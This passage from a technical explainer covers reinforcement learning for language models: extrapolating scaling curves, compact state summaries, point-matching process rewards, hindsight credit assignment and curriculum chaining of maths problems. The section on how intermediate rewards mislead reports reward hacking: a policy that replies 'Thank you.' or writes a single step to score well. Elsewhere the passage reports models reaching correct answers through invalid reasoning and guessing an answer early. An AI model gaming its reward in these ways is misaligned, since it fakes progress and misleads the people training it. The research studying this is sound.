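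The curve separates methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher ceiling. Some choices, such as the order of the problems and the way of scaling advantages, mainly affected speed, while others changed the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led in short runs had lower ceilings, so comparing only the final scores of a short experiment can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

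A good fit doesn't prove that the ceiling is real, however. In their October 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule:

$$R(C) = R_0 + k \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at a reference amount of computation $C_{\text{ref}}$, and every doubling of computation raises the success rate by the same amount. This can't continue forever, because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but Meta reported gains of this kind in April 2026 for its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs with Qwen3-14B-Base and then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation.

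Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and the straight line were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the straight line overestimated them. The early results therefore couldn't show which curve would fit the later ones.

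Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curves on held-out problems from the training dataset, which is easier than predicting performance in another field. Average scores were easier to predict than scores on single benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues derive both curves from their simplified model of strategy choice, assuming a single training prompt and a language model that no longer gets better at carrying out its strategies. Both curves are then close to the true one over a limited stretch of training, with an error below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. This explains why such different formulas can fit the same run, and why it is unsafe to extrapolate either one far beyond the data. The tests in both studies reached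 only two to three times the computation used for the fit, whereas computation increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

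## Can shorter states or earlier rewards make the problem easier?

Researchers use critics and group averages to try to estimate values accurately without changing the problem. They have also changed the problem so that there is less to estimate. Some replace the full text with a shorter state, some reward parts of a response before the end, and some begin with short tasks and lengthen them.

### A state that keeps only what matters

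A small table was enough for Bellman's gold-mining problem because many histories led to the same state. In text, no two histories lead to the same state, so Yuan and Xie replace the history with a compact state that contains everything relevant to later choices and nothing else.

The first test used a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. Two small networks were trained on this task with deep Q-learning. One received the current position, so it had only ten possible inputs. The other received the list of earlier actions, and there are 1,023 such lists with fewer than ten actions. The first network learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the second hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

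The next test used Qwen3-4B and three grid puzzles: Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. The model wrote one move at a time and earned a reward of 1 only for a solved puzzle. After a short supervised warm-up, it trained with GRPO. The real game supplied the boards during training, and a second model predicted them during testing. The table gives the average success rate in percent before and after reinforcement learning, with 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

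| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves so far | 16.1 → 93.5 | 0.2 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Current board | 34.2 → 97.1 | 0.4 → 76.1 | 0.1 → 75.0 |
| All boards and moves so far | 8.6 → 91.1 | 1.4 → 57.4 | 0.3 → 44.4 |

Coverage also grew. On Futoshiki, pass@128 rose from 11% to 85% with the current board, but only from 5% to 7% with the list of moves. The model that received all the boards did worse than the one with only the current board, even though it had more information. The extra history can't help in these puzzles, and it again makes equivalent situations look different.

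Yuan and Xie also trained models using the calculated optimal advantage of every move instead of the estimate from the final reward. The model with the list of moves then solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles, not far behind the 64.8% solved by the model with the current board. In a separate experiment, supervised training on 24,000 examples brought the model with the list of moves to 57.9%. So the model could learn to play Futoshiki from the list of moves, but not when it had to rely on rare final rewards. In Sokoban, however, supervised training reached only 2.2% with the list of moves, compared with 56.2% with boards, which suggests that keeping track of the board was a serious obstacle in itself.

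The model had to give each move without writing any reasoning. When Yuan and Xie allowed reasoning, the model tended to work out future boards in its text and solve the whole puzzle at once. A model that can write down the current board itself may gain much less from being given it.

### Where the saving comes from

Yuan and Xie also prove a bound on how far training can fall short of the best policy. They assume that actions have predictable results and that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the policy after $t$ updates is in state $s$ at a given step and takes action $a$, and let $p^*(s,a)$ be the same probability for the best policy. The most successful policy found during training earns less than the best policy by at most

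$$H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}) + 2H^3\varepsilon_{P}, \qquad C^2 = \max\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p^*(s,a)}{p_t(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The average in $C^2$ is over the states and actions of the policy being trained, and the maximum is over all steps and updates. $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimisation, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the typical error of the estimated advantages. The program that tracks the compact state gets the next state wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_P$. If the model uses the full history, the last term disappears, but $C$ then compares the probabilities of whole histories.

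Suppose the best policy digs five times in each of two gold mines, in one particular order, while the current policy chooses mines at random. The current policy follows that order for all ten digs with probability 1/1,024, so $C$ is 32. With compact states, 252 orders lead to the same state, so $C$ is only about 2, and the same error in the advantages does one sixteenth of the harm.

A small number of states doesn't guarantee this saving. In the combination lock, only one sequence of nine actions reaches the last position in nine steps. A random policy takes that sequence once in 512 attempts on average, however we describe the state, so the bound is no better. The network with the compact state probably learned faster because a wrong action returned it to a position it had already trained on, whereas the other network received a new history.

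The drawback of the compact state is the last term, which grows with the cube of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, where the maximum total reward is 100, keeping this term below 1 requires the program that tracks the state to make less than one error per two million moves. This is a worst case, and many errors will do less damage.

### When nobody supplies the state

In a board game, the rules determine the state. Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and error messages as the state in a programming task, and the results proved so far as the state in a mathematical proof. Ordinary reasoning has no such record, so a program or a model has to write one.

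A short summary of a history is a valid state only if all histories with that summary have the same prospects. When adding 17 and 25, we have to remember both the digit 2 and the carried 1 after the units column. A summary that keeps only the 2 leads to the answer 32 instead of 42.

A model can learn to write its own summary. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the program deleted everything except the prompt, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model could solve the problem only if those last tokens contained what it still needed, so the final reward favoured chunks that ended with useful notes. With up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, the model did at least as well on maths as one that kept the whole text.

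Splitting the reasoning into chunks of fixed size mainly reduces computation. The model uses all the tokens still in the text to produce each new one, so reasoning ten times as long normally takes about a hundred times as much of this work. With fixed-size chunks, it takes only ten times as much. For responses that average 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 7 months instead of 27.

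This does little to reduce the number of states. A vocabulary of 50,000 still allows about 10<sup>18,800</sup> possible texts of 4,000 tokens, and the same notes worded differently are still different states. The method also depends on coverage. Many existing models could already continue from such fragments without extra training, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on.

Another approach trains a separate summariser. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) rewards the summariser when a frozen model continues from the summary much as it would have continued from the full text. This comes close to the formal requirement for a state, and the training needs no correct answers. Accuracy improved on maths problems and puzzles with a budget of 32,000 tokens, and the method also worked with 128,000. But a summary can earn the reward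 by preserving the model's mistakes along with its progress. *ReSum* (2026) argues that summarising during reasoning doesn't lower the expected reward, assuming the summary is faithful, which is difficult to achieve.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for short Python programs that update an agent's record after every action. A language model proposed changes to the programs, and the search kept those that preserved success with less text. The programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% on simulated household tasks and up to 57% on simulated science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The agent itself never changed, so the study shows that it can act without most of its history, but not that it would learn faster from the shorter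 record.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

A process reward can make learning easier even if the state remains the full text. Real tasks lack the perfect token-by-token checker that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem assumes, so researchers have looked for signs of progress that are easier to obtain.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, take one reference solution for each problem and list its intermediate results, called reasoning points. They divide each response into segments. After each segment, a judge, which can be another language model, counts how many of the listed points the response has reached. If $\phi_k$ is the count after segment $k$, the reward for that segment is

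$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$$

A response with counts of 1, 2, 2 and 2 therefore receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for its four segments. Training can reinforce the first two segments even if the final answer is wrong.

Simply counting the points a response reaches would undervalue unusual solutions. A correct response that takes another route may reach only two of ten points, while a failed one reaches nine. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the response has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer earns all ten points. They prove that this reward has the same best policies as an outcome reward, provided that some policy always finds the answer.

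Without this condition, partial credit can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a full solution earns ten points. One approach solves the problem half the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another never solves it but always earns six points. The first averages five points and the second averages six.

Partial credit reduces the noise in the gradient. Suppose a solution has $n$ points, and the policy reaches each with probability $p$ once it has reached those it depends on. With an outcome reward, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $p^n$, the probability of a complete success. At $p = 0.8$, a 24-point solution needs about 36 times as many sampled responses as an 8-point one for an equally reliable gradient. Scoring the whole response by the fraction of points reached makes the squared ratio fall only as $1/n$. With a separate reward for each segment, the squared ratio stays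 roughly constant if every point depends on the one before, and grows with $n$ if the points are independent. These results assume that the policy's choices at different points affect each other only through these dependencies.

Fu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a collection of generated maths problems. The length of a problem is the number of links between the given facts and the answer. After 400 million training tokens, the success rates in percent were:

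| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one score per response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Segment rewards helped on the longer problems but not on the shortest. Rewarding logical correctness worked badly throughout, perhaps because a step can be valid without bringing the solution any closer.

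Progressive point matching had mixed results on ordinary maths problems. Its accuracy was 37.9% on the 2025 HMMT competition, compared with 35.4% for GRPO, but 53.5% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 56.0% for GRPO. The benefit was clearer on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens, where the method did better than both GRPO and a method that shows the model the beginning of a reference solution.

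On these hard problems, a model trained with at most 4,000 tokens per response did better than one trained with 8,000 when both could use 16,000 in the final test. The model trained with 8,000 learned to guess an answer early and stop. The one trained with 4,000 never succeeded during training, so it could earn rewards only by making progress.

The lower variance depends on outside information. Stronger models wrote the reference solutions for the maths experiments, and the judge has to read the response after every segment. The judge can also be wrong. To choose the judge's instructions, Fu and colleagues gave the model longer and longer parts of the reference solution and measured how often it finished correctly. The judge's count should rise with this success rate, so they were checking the judge against sampled values, much as other researchers check a critic.

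### Credit in hindsight for agents

Another problem with group averages is that, for agents, a baseline that reduces noise at the start can add noise later. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time, but its chance rises to 80% if its first search succeeds and drops to 5% if the search fails. A group average gives every later action the same baseline of 0.3. After a failed search, the average squared credit is then 0.11, compared with 0.05 without a baseline.

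Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it could grow as they allowed more turns. Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), gives each action its own credit without training a critic. An embedding model turns each action and its situation into a list of numbers, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact end up close together. HPO then compares the actions in successful episodes with all the actions the agent takes. It looks for the scoring function $v$ that makes

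$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v(z)]$$

as large as possible, where $z$ is an embedded action. The scores of two actions may not differ by more than the distance between them. Actions close to those in successful episodes therefore tend to score high, and similar actions get similar scores. HPO averages this score with GRPO's usual credit for the whole episode, using an adjustable weight.

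If $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions, the scores can't differ by more than $D$, so their variance is at most $D^2/4$. The variance of the ordinary unbiased signal has no such limit. But these scores are biased, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Searches for the winner of the 1996 and the 1998 election may lie close together, and so get similar scores, even if only one is useful. Hista, which averages the rewards of similar prefixes, similarly accepts bias in exchange for lower variance.

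In the main experiments, agents used a search engine to answer questions from seven benchmarks. HPO took its successful episodes either from current training (online) or from a fixed collection that the starting model had produced (offline). TextCraft is a text game about crafting items. The scores are percentages:

| Task and model | PPO | GRPO | HPO, online | HPO, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
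| Search, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.0 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

The search results are averages over three runs. Calculating the scores took about two seconds per training step, or 0.8% of the total time. With a fixed collection of successes, HPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed. But the starting model must have succeeded sometimes to supply that collection, so HPO still needs coverage.

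### How intermediate rewards mislead

Let $b(y)$ be the amount by which intermediate rewards change the total for response $y$. Training then follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] + \mathbb{E}[b(y)]$$

and sampling more responses doesn't remove the second part. It does no harm if $b(y)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, the policy can earn more by raising $b$ without solving more problems.

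Even a reasonable formula can have this effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a process reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each receive a total reward of −1.05, while a single step with the same probability receives −0.11. Unless something offsets this, the policy can increase its total reward by writing fewer steps, even if each one is longer.

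*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this behaviour in actual training, although the cause there was a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. The model eventually wrote its whole solution as a single step. In other cases it replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, and it gave these replies high scores. Adding a reward for verified final answers helped, but a run that also doubled the process rewards collapsed at training step 365.

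A model can also earn an outcome reward by reaching the correct answer through invalid reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to prevent this with a stricter reward, which counts a correct answer only if every step passes a check. The stricter rule makes rewards rarer, so it loses some of the signal that process rewards are supposed to add.

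### Lengthening the task step by step

Intermediate rewards are unnecessary if the model can already complete the task fairly often. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) creates such tasks by chaining school maths problems from GSM8K. In one chain, someone earns $10 by babysitting, and the next problem uses that number to set the price of a wallet. The model sees the whole chain at once and gets a reward only for the last answer. Training starts with single problems, then moves to chains of two, three, four and five.

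Let $q_j$ be the probability of getting step $j$ right when all earlier steps are right. The probability of completing a chain of length $h$ is then $s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$. For a batch of $N$ responses, Motwani and colleagues show that the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to

$$N s_h$$

As in the earlier one-parameter example, the expected number of successes is what matters. If every $q_j$ is 0.8, expecting 100 successes takes about 305 responses on chains of 5, 8,700 on chains of 20, and 7 million on chains of 50.

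A curriculum keeps $s_h$ from becoming so small. To complete half of all chains of length 20, the model has to get each step right about 96.6% of the time. If it achieves this accuracy at each length before moving on, it will reach every new step in at least half of its attempts. The number of responses needed per update then grows linearly with the length of the final chain instead of exponentially. Rewarding each correct step would give the same growth rate, so the curriculum can replace a step-by-step checker. The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters in addition to the shared ones, and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps.

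The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 200 training steps at each length. The other methods in the table had the same amount of computation, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
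| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Length 5 only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to length 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Each stage prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6% before the model had trained on chains of that length. On chains of six to eight, the final model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) than the starting model did.

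Getting better at single problems wasn't enough to solve long chains of them. The starting model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills beyond those needed for single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because training moved to the next stage long before the model had mastered the current one. After training on chains of two, the model solved only 56% of them.

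Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or about one and a half more of the competition's 30 problems. After training on single problems, it was 6.9%. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic puzzles but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry.

The curriculum needs tasks that trainers can build up in stages, and many long agent tasks don't come in shorter versions with checkable answers. Motwani and colleagues also tried using fewer long chains and more short ones. With a mild shift towards short chains, the model reached about the same accuracy but needed more training tokens.
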